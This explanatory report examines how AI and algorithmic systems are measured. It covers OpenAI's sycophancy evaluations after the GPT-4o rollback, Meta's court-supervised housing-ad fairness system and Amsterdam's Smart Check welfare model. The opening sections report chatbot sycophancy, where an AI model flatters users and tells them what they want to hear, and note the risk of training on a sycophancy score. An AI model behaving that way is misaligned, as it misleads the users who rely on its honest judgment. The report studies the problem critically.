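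OpenAI promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process and to improve its offline tests and A/B experiments. It also promised to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, and to act on qualitative signals "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". The second promise is harder for outsiders to check, because a sycophancy score can appear in a published report, but a launch blocked because testers dislike the model may never become public. In July 2025, Georgetown Law complained that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. The company has since let in outsiders to evaluate alignment, safeguards and monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

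### Sycophancy measurements since the rollback

OpenAI reported sycophancy figures about three months later, when it released GPT-5. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety testing, the company ran its models on a fixed set of messages that resembled real traffic and could provoke a bad response. Lower scores are better. The most recent GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052, and its slower reasoning model 0.040.

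OpenAI also measured sycophancy in live traffic. In a random sample of responses from early A/B tests, it was 69% less common with the fast GPT-5 model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. The offline score had fallen by 64%, so the two methods roughly agree. In April, OpenAI had no such figure for sycophancy before or after launch.

These results are encouraging but leave questions open. OpenAI called the live measurement preliminary and gave only the relative change. A 69% fall in sycophantic responses could be from 10% of all responses to 3.1%, or from 1% to 0.31%. The comparison was with the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn. OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal when it trained GPT-5, which raises the problem of metrics becoming targets.

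Surge AI, a company that sells data and human evaluations to AI developers, describes a backlash from users who found the new model, GPT-5, stiff and robotic and thought GPT-4o more human. These users may have missed GPT-4o's warmth more than its flattery. Still, a company that relied only on user ratings could drift back towards the April model.

In October 2025, OpenAI added tests for emotional reliance, one of the subjects that had not moved beyond research in April. OpenAI reported that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and measured a 65–80% reduction in undesirable responses in sensitive conversations. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* cautions that the company built the new tests around cases its models were handling badly, so the error rates don't represent average traffic.

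The company went further in March 2026 with Model Spec Evals, which test as many of the Spec's statements as possible with a few examples each. OpenAI reported that GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and the fast version of GPT-5 in 82%. Scores changed little after that. The fast version of GPT-5.3 reached 84%, while the reasoning models went from 89% for GPT-5 to 87% for GPT-5.4. OpenAI acknowledges that the comparison is a little unfair to older models because it judged them against newer policies.

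An overall compliance rate might not have shown the April problem. If 2% of the test cases dealt with sycophancy, failing all of them would lower the rate by only two percentage points. OpenAI has separate assessments for sycophancy, which are more likely to reveal a sudden change.

All of these figures come from OpenAI's measurements of its own products, and users still complain about flattery. For TechRadar's *ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless*, a journalist ran five tests to check claims that ChatGPT's flattery was as bad as ever, and formed a more favourable impression. Five tests are too few to settle the matter, because even a chatbot that passed all five could have a true failure rate as high as 45% at the usual 95% confidence level.

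### The Model Spec after October 2026

OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI sets out five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. It dropped most of its guidance on style but kept the principle against sycophancy. Constantin (2026) writes in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the model should not tell people what it thinks they want to hear.

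The new Spec also explains more of its reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes a passage warning that a model that "optimizes for immediate approval" fails people where they most need its abilities. The passage also warns against the opposite error, privately deciding what someone "really" wants and acting on that. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it, but the user still decides whether to send it.

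Testing a model against this version is harder. A judge can fairly easily label a response that praises a terrible plan, but to decide whether a warning about an email was helpful or patronising, the judge needs some idea of what the user would think after reflection, which the conversation may not reveal. Good examples in the Spec would help, but Mowshowitz finds that many of the new ones have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. Mowshowitz otherwise considers the new Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. Constantin reports that OpenAI concedes its models "do not yet fully reflect" what it has written.

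## What happened when a court made a fairness metric binding? Meta's housing advertisements

In April 2025, OpenAI had a principle against flattery but no metric for it in its release process. Meta was in nearly the opposite position with its housing advertisements. From January 2023, it had a precise fairness metric, numerical targets, an outside firm that checked the results, and a federal court that could step in if the company broke the agreement.

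### The lawsuit and the settlement

The US Fair Housing Act bans discrimination in housing, including in advertisements, by race, color, religion, sex, disability, national origin or whether someone has children. The US Department of Justice's *Complaint* (2022) alleged that Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had broken this law in three ways. Until 2019 it let housing advertisers exclude people by sex, among other traits. It offered a tool that relied partly on sex to find people who resembled an advertiser's existing customers. Its algorithms also helped decide who in an advertiser's chosen audience would see an advertisement, by predicting who was likely to click on it.

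Meta could deal with the first two by removing options. The third is harder because an advertisement may go mostly to white women if the software predicts that they will click more, even if the landlord asked to reach everyone in a city. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) cites earlier audits in which Meta's system delivered housing and job advertisements unevenly by race and sex even though the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience.

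Meta denied wrongdoing, and the case ended without a ruling on whether it had broken the law. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), Meta stopped using the customer-matching tool for housing, promised to build a system that would even out delivery by sex and estimated race, and paid a civil penalty of $115,054. That was the maximum under the Act, but Meta earned about as much from advertising every 32 seconds in 2021. If the settlement changed Meta's incentives, it probably did so through court oversight and publicity, since, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, this was the first case the US government had brought under the Act over algorithmic bias.

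The settlement did not specify how even the delivery had to be. The two sides had to agree on targets around the end of 2022, or the settlement would lapse. They reached agreement in January 2023, as the department announced in *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*, which extended the court's oversight to 27 June 2026. Meta therefore helped set its own targets, although the government had to accept them.

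### Correcting delivery while an advertisement runs

Whenever Meta has a space to fill on somebody's screen, it holds an instant auction among the advertisements aimed at that person. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula for an advertisement's score:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

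The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that this person will click or take another action the advertiser wants. Advertisers usually set only a budget, and Meta's software bids for them.

Suppose an advertisement for a flat has a bid of 5 and a quality score of 0.02, and the software predicts a 2% chance that a certain woman will click and a 1.5% chance that a certain man will (all of these numbers are invented):

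woman: 5 × 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.12

man: 5 × 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.095

If the best competing advertisement scores 0.11 for both of them, only the woman sees the flat. Nobody told the software to prefer women.

Meta's Variance Reduction System changes the bids. While an advertisement runs, the system periodically compares the people who have seen it with the people who were eligible to. If too few men have seen it, the system can raise the bid for people it expects to correct the imbalance, or lower the bid for others. Multiplying the bid by 1.3 raises the man's score to

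5 × 1.3 × 0.015 + 0.02 = 0.1175

and he now sees the flat.

The software that decides whether to raise or lower a bid receives a numerical summary of the person and the latest measurement of the imbalance, but not the person's sex or race. It has learned from past data which adjustments tend to reduce the imbalance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) points out that if the system achieves its goal, the effect is no different from using sex and race directly. This seems unavoidable, because software has to distinguish men from women, at least indirectly, to correct an imbalance between them.

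A release gate blocks a bad version and leaves people to fix it. In Meta's system, the measurement triggers the correction automatically, so nobody has to check a dashboard or persuade a product manager to act each time an advertisement's delivery becomes too imbalanced. People still had to decide what to measure and how much imbalance to allow.

### Variance and coverage

Variance is the distance between the eligible audience and the actual one. Both are shares of impressions, where an impression is one display of an advertisement to one person:

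variance = ½ × Σ |eligible share − actual share|

The sum runs over the groups. If the eligible audience is 50% women and the actual one is 58% women, then

½ × (|0.50 − 0.58| + |0.50 − 0.42|) = 0.08

The variance is 8%, so 8% of the impressions would have to move from women to men for the two audiences to match.

For race, the settlement uses four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and everyone else. Suppose their eligible shares are 10%, 20%, 60% and 10%, and the advertisement's impressions divide 0%, 20%, 70% and 10%:

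½ × (0.10 + 0 + 0.10 + 0) = 0.10

This advertisement meets a 10% limit even though no Black user saw it. A 10% limit is therefore fairly weak protection for a small group, so the settlement's stricter 5% limit matters a lot.

The eligible shares also depend on how much people use Meta's apps, because each person is weighted by the number of advertisements of any kind they saw in the previous 30 days. If 100 eligible women saw 50 advertisements each and 100 eligible men saw 75 each, women's eligible share would be 40%. One practical reason for this weighting is that Meta has few chances to show housing advertisements to someone who rarely opens Facebook. But a group that uses the apps less can therefore see fewer housing advertisements without any variance.

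Coverage is the share of advertisements at or under a variance limit. If 900 of 1,000 advertisements have a variance of 10% or less, coverage at the 10% limit is 90%. Meta had eight coverage targets, one for each combination of characteristic (sex or race), variance limit (5% or 10%), and number of impressions (at least 300 or more than 1,000).

### Estimating race from surname and location

Meta knows most users' sex from their profiles but doesn't record their race. It estimates race with a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, which combines a person's surname with their ZIP code. Suppose that 45% of Americans with a certain surname are Black, 48% are white and 7% belong to other groups. One of them lives in a ZIP code that contains 4 of every 10,000 Black Americans but only 1 of every 10,000 people in each other group. The method multiplies the surname share by the location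 figure:

Black: 0.45 × 4 = 1.80

white: 0.48 × 1 = 0.48

other: 0.07 × 1 = 0.07

Dividing each by the total of 2.35 gives a 77% chance that this person is Black. Meta uses a cut-off of 50%, so it counts the person as Black. If the same person moved to a ZIP code with equal shares of every group, the estimates would return to 45%, 48% and 7%. None of these passes the cut-off, so the method couldn't assign the person to a group. A higher cut-off would make the assignments more accurate but leave more people unassigned.

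Meta then adds random noise to the group totals, so that nobody can work backwards from them to an individual's estimated race.

### Results from 2023 to 2024

The outside reviewer was Guidehouse, a consulting firm. Its first report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023), covers January to April 2023, and its fifth, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), covers May to August 2024. The table gives coverage for housing advertisements with at least 300 impressions.

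| Measure | First target | Jan–Apr 2023 | Final target | Sep–Dec 2023 | Jan–Apr 2024 | May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, within 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.8% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, within 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 83.8% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Race, within 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 81.3% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Race, within 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 58.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

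Meta met every target in all four of these periods, and Guidehouse found the same for May to August 2023. Between the first and fifth reports, coverage rose by 6 to 12 percentage points. Most of the improvement on sex came in 2023, when the targets were rising. Race coverage at the 5% limit kept improving afterwards, from 58.8% to 64.0%, although the target stayed at 56.8%. Meta may have wanted a safety margin, or its engineers may have got better at raising coverage.

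The table can't show how much the system changed delivery, because the first report covers a period when the system was already running. The results are also less impressive when measured by how many housing advertisements exceeded the limits for race. In the summer of 2024, 36% exceeded the 5% limit and about 16% exceeded the 10% limit. Meta complied because the targets allowed up to 43% and 20%.

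### What could the reviewer check?

Meta proposed Guidehouse as the reviewer, the government consented, and Meta paid its fees. The settlement had some safeguards. A firm that had already worked for either side on the case couldn't be the reviewer, and a dispute over access to information could go to the court.

Meta gave Guidehouse totals for each advertisement, such as the number of impressions that went to each group. Guidehouse recalculated variance and coverage from these totals, and its results differed from Meta's by 0.0% on every measure. This shows that Meta did the final arithmetic correctly, but the recalculation would have reproduced any errors in the totals. Imana and colleagues note that Guidehouse also ran no test advertisements of its own.

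To examine the earlier steps, Guidehouse invented a set of users and advertisements, had Meta process them, and compared the results with its own. Questions about one of these tests led Meta to discover that its live system had been drawing samples of eligible users that were too small, according to Guidehouse's third report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (March 2024). Meta expected to receive at least 75% of the users it requested for a sample, but in data from late 2023 about one sample in ten fell below that level. Meta replaced the faulty component in January 2024. In the fourth report, *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (June 2024), Guidehouse noted that Meta's calculation had left out some housing advertisements that also carried another label, such as employment. Guidehouse estimated the effect of both faults and concluded that Meta had still met its targets.

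In the invented data, privacy noise reduced the share of advertisements within the 5% limit from 54.2% to 32.9%. In 30 runs on identical impressions, one advertisement's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%. Noise usually makes two similar audiences look less alike, so Meta's true coverage may be better than the reported figures. But many of the invented advertisements had a variance close to 5%, where a little noise can change whether they meet the limit, so the effect on real advertisements could be much smaller.

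Errors in estimating race can work in the opposite direction. Suppose that an eligible audience is half Black and half white, and that only 30% of an advertisement's impressions go to Black users. The true variance is 20%. If the method mistakes a fifth of each group for the other, the measured Black share of impressions is

0.30 × 0.8 + 0.70 × 0.2 = 0.38

The eligible audience still looks half Black, so the measured variance is only 12%. Guidehouse found that the results on its invented data were sensitive to the 50% cut-off, but accepted the cut-off because researchers, companies and regulators commonly use it. That is a reasonable defence of Meta's choice, but common use doesn't show how accurate the estimates are for Meta's users.

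### What the targets leave out

An advertiser cares about reach, the number of different people who see an advertisement, but the settlement counts impressions. Imana and colleagues give the example of an advertisement that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If women make up half the eligible audience, the variance is zero.

Coverage also gives every advertisement the same weight, whether it has 1,000 impressions or a million, so a company could concentrate on the small ones and leave the biggest uncorrected. Imana and colleagues estimated the possible effect using about 33,000 political advertisements that ran on Meta in 2024, because comparable housing data wasn't public. If Meta had left out the largest 19%, which the race target at the 10% limit would permit, 79% of all impressions would have gone uncorrected.

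There is no evidence that Meta did this. In summer 2024, coverage on all four measures was higher for housing advertisements with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider set. But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is still small, so a separate target for the largest advertisers would be more reassuring.

In *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, an explainer for the US nonprofit Upturn, Ebadolahi (2025) objects that the system covers only race and sex. The Fair Housing Act also protects disabled people and families with children, among others. The system also doesn't consider combinations of traits. Suppose the eligible audience is split equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men. If half the impressions go to Black men and half to white women, the variance is zero for both sex and race, even though no Black woman has seen the advertisement.

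A company can also reduce variance by levelling down, which the settlement does not prohibit. This means showing an advertisement to fewer people in the favoured group without showing it to more people in the other. If 600 women and 400 men would have seen an advertisement for a flat, cutting the number of women to 400 makes the audience even, but no more men see the advertisement.

### An independent test

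Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside, with only the access any advertiser has. They ran each advertisement twice, once with Meta's housing label, which turns the system on, and once without. Because Meta may reject a housing advertisement that lacks the label, they used six non-housing advertisements, including ones for a hair product, golf, universities and insurance. Each ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and sex, and arranged them so that they could tell a viewer's race from the viewer's location. They made 36 paired comparisons, half on race and half on sex.

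The system did what the settlement required. Variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the system, but below 10% in all 18 with it, and below 5% in 15. Variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 cases, so there was less to correct. The researchers couldn't see Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they estimated them from the average delivery of the corrected advertisements. This method favours the system because it assumes that the corrections were right on average. But the estimates closely matched the share of each group that Meta had found among its users when the researchers uploaded the voter lists, so the result is probably sound.

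With the system on, delivery was more even, but advertisements reached 9.82% fewer people on average and the price of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. For the hair product, which would otherwise have gone mostly to Black users, both compared groups lost viewers in four of six comparisons. Levelling down therefore seems to have happened in practice, as well as being a loophole. The two copies of each advertisement ran on separate audiences, so differences in competing advertisers could explain some of the gap in an individual pair, but probably not a fairly consistent pattern across 36 pairs.

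Evening out delivery may not have to cost this much. Imana and colleagues split the $20 into four campaigns of $5, for Black women, Black men, white women and white men. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, which suggests that Meta's system wastes some of the advertisers' money. Most advertisers don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budget using its own estimates. It would then be openly allocating money by race and sex, which it may prefer to avoid for legal reasons.

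Meta had voluntarily extended the system to job and credit advertisements, but the settlement's targets applied only to housing. Imana and colleagues ran the hair product advertisement three times under each label. With the housing label, about 43–44% of impressions went to Black users. With the job or credit label, the share was 55–60%, much closer to the 60–65% with no label, and variance stayed above 10%.

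The system worked well only under the label for which a court could enforce a target, although Meta had the same metric and software for all three. If companies neglect fairness mainly because they can't measure it, the system should have worked about equally well under each label. This is better evidence for the importance of incentives than the speech recognition case, but it comes from a single advertisement, and the difference could have a technical cause. For instance, Meta trained the system on past data and may have tuned it more carefully for housing. But the choice of which category to tune carefully probably also depends on which one has a legal target.

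### After court oversight

The court never had to enforce the targets in the periods covered by the five published reports. If Meta had missed one, it would have had to explain why and how it planned to fix the problem. After two consecutive failures, the parties could have started a dispute process, which required at least 60 days of talks before the government could take an alleged violation to the judge. Meta could have kept running housing advertisements throughout.

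Public reporting seems to have stopped well before the oversight was due to end. The U.S. Department of Justice's page on the case lists nothing later than a December 2024 revision of the fifth report. Prosecutors in New York last updated their page, *Updates On Meta Platforms, Inc.'s Compliance With Settlement Agreement To Address Discrimination* (2025), in January 2025. Meta still had to send the government a report every four months. The settlement doesn't require anyone to publish these reports, so later ones may well exist.

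The court record showed no new entries between January 2023 and November 2025, so neither side had asked the judge to extend or enforce the agreement by then. Unless one of them did so later, Meta's duties to run the system and report on it expired on 27 June 2026. Neither Meta nor the department appears to have announced what has happened to the system since. Meta has some reason to keep it, because the government's promise not to sue over the same practices lasted only as long as the agreement, and the government could now bring a new case over later conduct.

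Outsiders can test without Meta's permission whether the system still works. The 36 comparisons needed 72 advertisements, with a combined budget of $1,440. If the housing label no longer makes delivery more even, Meta has probably weakened the system or switched it off.

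## Do the numbers measure what the principles mean, and what happens when they become targets?

Under Meta's settlement, a housing advertisement that no Black user saw could still meet the 10% limit for race, though few people would call that outcome fair. Any metric can be met while the principle behind it is violated, and this becomes more likely once a launch date or a legal agreement depends on the number.

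### Constructs and the quantities that stand in for them

Fairness, a patient's need for care, and a teacher's skill cannot be observed directly. Social scientists call such things constructs, and measure them by observing something else and assuming the two are connected. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applies this idea to AI, and argues that many of the harms described in research on unfair software come from a mismatch between a construct and the quantity used to measure it.

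Some US healthcare programs, for example, offer extra help to patients with complicated conditions and use software to pick out those who seem to need it most. Many of the models in this software predicted what a patient's care would cost and treated cost as a measure of need. But someone who has trouble getting to a doctor costs less than an equally sick person who doesn't. When Obermeyer and colleagues examined one such model, only 18% of the patients it selected were Black, and Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same predicted costs. Even a perfect forecast of cost would have the same fault.

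A measure can also be unreliable, giving different results when nothing has changed. A respected New York teacher with over 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a measure of effectiveness one year and 96 the next. In the UK, the software for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, measured income over a rolling month that began when a person made a claim. Human Rights Watch reported that someone who received £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits as a result. Jacobs and Wallach suggest that the developers might have anticipated this by moving the start date and checking whether the measured income stayed the same.

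Showing construct validity takes more kinds of evidence. Jacobs and Wallach describe seven aspects of it and stress that it is always a matter of degree. The table applies these aspects to the error rate of the fictional benefits office's chatbot.

| Aspect | What the office would ask about its error rate |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Does 1.9% look plausible to an experienced adviser? |
| Content validity | Does the rate cover everything "accurate advice" means, such as answers that are correct but impossible to follow? |
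| Convergent validity | Does it rise and fall with other sound measures, such as advisers' own checks? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it partly track something else, such as the length of the answers? |
| Predictive validity | Do people who got flagged answers lose payments more often? |
| Hypothesis validity | Is it higher for benefits with complicated rules, as one would expect? |
| Consequential validity | What do staff do differently because of the number? |

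Agreement between measures can mislead if the measures share a flaw. COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, counts a new arrest as a new offence. Its scores would probably agree with those of other tools that count arrests. But police sometimes arrest innocent people, and many crimes lead to no arrest, so this agreement would be weak evidence that any of the tools measures crime.

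### Do AI benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

A benchmark is a set of test items with a rule for scoring them. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles about language model benchmarks from leading conferences. They found recurring weaknesses in how researchers defined what they wanted to measure, chose the tasks and scored the answers, and they published a checklist for designing better benchmarks. A poorly defined benchmark could still measure what it was meant to, so it helps to look at the scores as well.

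Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them about safety. They reasoned that two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models in roughly the same order. But the rankings from safety benchmarks on the same subject often agreed only weakly. Among benchmarks for abilities, a reasoning test often agreed as closely with knowledge tests as with other reasoning tests. In some cases, two benchmarks with the same format, such as multiple choice, agreed more closely than two on the same subject.

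Accuracy on BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social bias, is often the only bias result in companies' reports on new models. A typical question might describe a young man and an old man at a computer shop and ask which had forgotten a password. If the text doesn't reveal the answer, the model should choose "can't tell". Desai and colleagues found that the models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks. This makes some sense, since a careful reader will notice that the text doesn't answer the question. A developer could therefore report steady progress on bias when its models have mainly become better at reading comprehension.

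Benchmarks with the same label can agree weakly and still be valid, because they may measure different things. One bias test might count stereotypes in stories while another checks whether a model refuses some groups' requests more often. Desai and colleagues also grouped the benchmarks themselves under fairly broad labels, which could explain some of the weak agreement. Either explanation is a problem for someone reading a dashboard, because a figure labelled "bias" would have ranked the models differently if the team had picked another test with the same label.

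The study gives some support for using several benchmarks. A team that ran three bias tests would at least find out that the results disagreed. It would still have to read the questions to work out why, and it couldn't tell from the disagreement alone which test to trust. When a model does the scoring, its errors add another validity problem. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) analyses this problem with Jacobs and Wallach's framework.

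### Fairness doesn't choose its own metric

Jacobs and Wallach describe fairness as "essentially contested", meaning that people understand it in several, sometimes conflicting, ways. They argue that disputes over fairness formulas are disputes about values, and that expressing these disputes in mathematics makes it harder for the people affected to take part.

In the earlier loan example, two fairness tests gave conflicting results for the same lender. It is often mathematically impossible for a team to satisfy every test at once. Suppose a model checks 1,000 welfare applications from each of two groups and flags some for investigation. Serious mistakes appear in 20% of group A's applications and 10% of group B's. In both groups, the model catches 60% of the applications with serious mistakes, and half of the applications it flags have them.

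| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications with a mistake | 200 | 100 |
| Correct flags | 120 | 60 |
| Wrong flags | 120 | 60 |
| Applications without a mistake | 800 | 900 |
| False-positive rate | 120/800 = 15% | 60/900 ≈ 6.7% |

The false-positive rate is the chance that the model will flag someone who made no mistake. It is more than twice as high in group A, although the model is equally good at finding mistakes in both groups and a flag is equally trustworthy in both. Chouldechova published the general relation in 2017. If p is the share of a group's applications that contain a mistake (the base rate), then

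false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × detection rate × (1 − precision)/precision

Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If two groups have different base rates but the same detection rate and precision, their false-positive rates must differ, unless all of the model's flags are correct or none are.

If the team lowered group A's false-positive rate to 6.7%, the model could wrongly flag only about 53 people in that group. If it still caught 120 mistakes, 69% of its flags in group A would be correct, compared with 50% in group B, so an investigator should trust a flag in group A more than one in group B. If the team instead kept precision at 50% in both groups, the model would catch only 53 of group A's 200 mistakes, or 27%.

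This conflict is small when the base rates are close. With base rates of 11% and 10%, and everything else unchanged, the false-positive rates would be 7.4% and 6.7%, a difference most people could accept. The result rules out only complete equality on all the measures, so a more accurate model can still reduce several differences at once.

In practice, the base rates are also uncertain because they come from labels that people assign. If investigators look harder at group A, they will find more mistakes there.

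### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam's welfare department had to make this choice for a real system. In 2019, it began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications deserved an investigation. Caseworkers already made that decision, but more than half of the investigations they started found nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a republished MIT Technology Review article. An investigator could ask for bank records, summon an applicant to city hall or sometimes visit their home unannounced. The city wanted fewer investigations and a larger share of them to be justified. *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), from the Dutch newspaper Trouw, adds that the main aim was to keep people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay back the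 excess.

The city had reason to be careful. The Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents. The resulting scandal brought down the government in 2021. Amsterdam followed most of the available advice on responsible AI. It trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations and gave it 15 pieces of information about each applicant, such as their assets and the number of addresses on file. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postal codes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. It chose a type of model whose predictions are relatively easy to explain, and it consulted data protection officials and Deloitte.

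Before using the model on anyone, the city ran it on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts then re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the original model's results on four fairness measures.

| What the measure asks | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
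|---|---|---|
| What share of applicants does the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of its flags are wrong? | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| What share of all applicants does it wrongly flag? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| What share of applicants with nothing wrong does it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model looks biased against Dutch applicants on the share of wrong flags and against non-Dutch applicants on the other three measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants whom the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a needless investigation harms people, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden.

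This is a sensible reason, but equalising the city's measure can still leave blameless applicants in one group more likely to be flagged than those in the other. The figures imply that the labels counted about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others as worth investigating. If the city had equalised its measure at 14%, an applicant with nothing wrong would have had a 26% chance of being flagged if Dutch and a 35% chance if not. The chances differ because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group is blameless, so the same share of wrong flags falls on a smaller part of the group.

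The labels were also open to doubt, because the city admitted that deciding what counted as "investigation-worthy" was partly subjective. If past caseworkers had been quicker to find fault with foreigners, the model would have learned to do the same, and the bias tests would have treated some of the caseworkers' mistakes as correct.

The city also tested its caseworkers for bias, which organisations rarely do before they replace people with a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, while the model was more likely to wrongly flag men and people without Dutch nationality. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag someone with a non-Western nationality as someone with a Western one.

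To correct this, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. Cases of non-Western applicants counted less if there were real problems and more if nothing was wrong. The city did the opposite for Western applicants. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of both groups. In internal tests, it was also 20% more accurate than the caseworkers.

The correction worsened disparities that the city's chosen metric didn't measure. Lighthouse Reports found that the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants in the share of wrong flags grew substantially. The original model had also been more likely to flag blameless full-time parents than other blameless applicants, and this gap grew too. The city hadn't tested for bias against parents.

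### What happened in the live pilot?

In the spring and summer of 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model was supposed to reduce the number of investigations, but it flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were correct about as often as theirs. The bias also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

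Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold set too low. More than half of the cases in the training data were worth investigating, whereas caseworkers had flagged only around 7% of people on welfare. This difference matters because the share of flags that are wrong depends on how common problems are. Suppose a model catches 60% of problem applications and wrongly flags 30% of the rest. If half of 1,000 applications have problems, it makes 300 correct flags and 150 wrong ones. If only a tenth do, the same model makes 60 correct flags and 270 wrong ones.

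A higher threshold could have dealt with that problem. The reversed bias is harder to explain, and some of it could be chance. Assuming that half of the applicants were women and that the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 17% of the women. With 1,600 applications, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about 9% of the time even if the model treated men and women equally. The pilot was too small to show whether the bias was real, but the city didn't need proof of bias to stop. It had promised a fair system, and Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not "definitely" say that the model wasn't discriminating.

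De Koning and others on the team wanted about another year to improve the model. In November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Outsiders know this much because the city gave them unusual access. Privacy law prevented the city from handing over individual records, so the journalists sent their tests to officials, who ran them and sent back totals. Lighthouse Reports says in *The Limits of Ethical AI* that it knows of no earlier arrangement like it. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. But the city had little reason to invent numbers that made its project look bad.

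### What measurement achieved in Amsterdam, and what it left open

Measurement was very useful in Amsterdam. The city tested its model before use, found a serious bias, tried to fix it, kept measuring and stopped when the results were bad. The corrected model had passed its offline tests but did badly in the pilot, which supports the case for production monitoring. By contrast, Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its fraud model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency had never audited its model for bias.

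The numbers may not have been enough on their own. Groot Wassink later said that a pilot that showed "enormous bias" would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. He was answering to a council soon after a national scandal, so we can't separate the effect of knowing about the bias from the effect of having to defend it in public.

The residents objected on different grounds. The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory group that included welfare recipients and their advocates, first heard about the plan in autumn 2021. In March 2022, before the city had its first bias results, the group wrote that "such an experiment affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It called the algorithm disproportionate because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

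No fairness metric could have resolved this objection. Even a model with equal results for every group would have subjected each applicant to an automated suspicion score, and the council's members didn't think a 3% fraud rate justified that. The city might have replied that Smart Check looked for errors as well as fraud, and that caseworkers were already screening everybody. Either way, the disagreement is about what the city may do to people who ask for help, and a lower error rate doesn't settle it.

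Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had been informally advising the city, thought officials were applying good methods to a bad idea. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who hadn't applied. Such a system could use similar data and pass similar fairness tests, but its mistakes would have very different consequences. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts similarly suggests that it might be better to prevent fraud in the first place.

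Supporters of measurement often reply that affected people should help define the harm. Amsterdam's experience partly supports this. The Participation Council's feedback led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. Its members might also have suggested testing for bias against parents, had the city asked them which groups to check. But the city didn't accept the council's main recommendation, which was to stop the project, and the council stopped taking part after six months. The City of Amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* presents the case as an example of "valuable input" and leaves out that recommendation. Evidence from elsewhere is limited. Deng and colleagues found that companies' efforts to involve outsiders often ran into friction. Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that organisations need established ways for affected people's knowledge to reach the designers, but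 their study doesn't test whether such arrangements lead to better systems.

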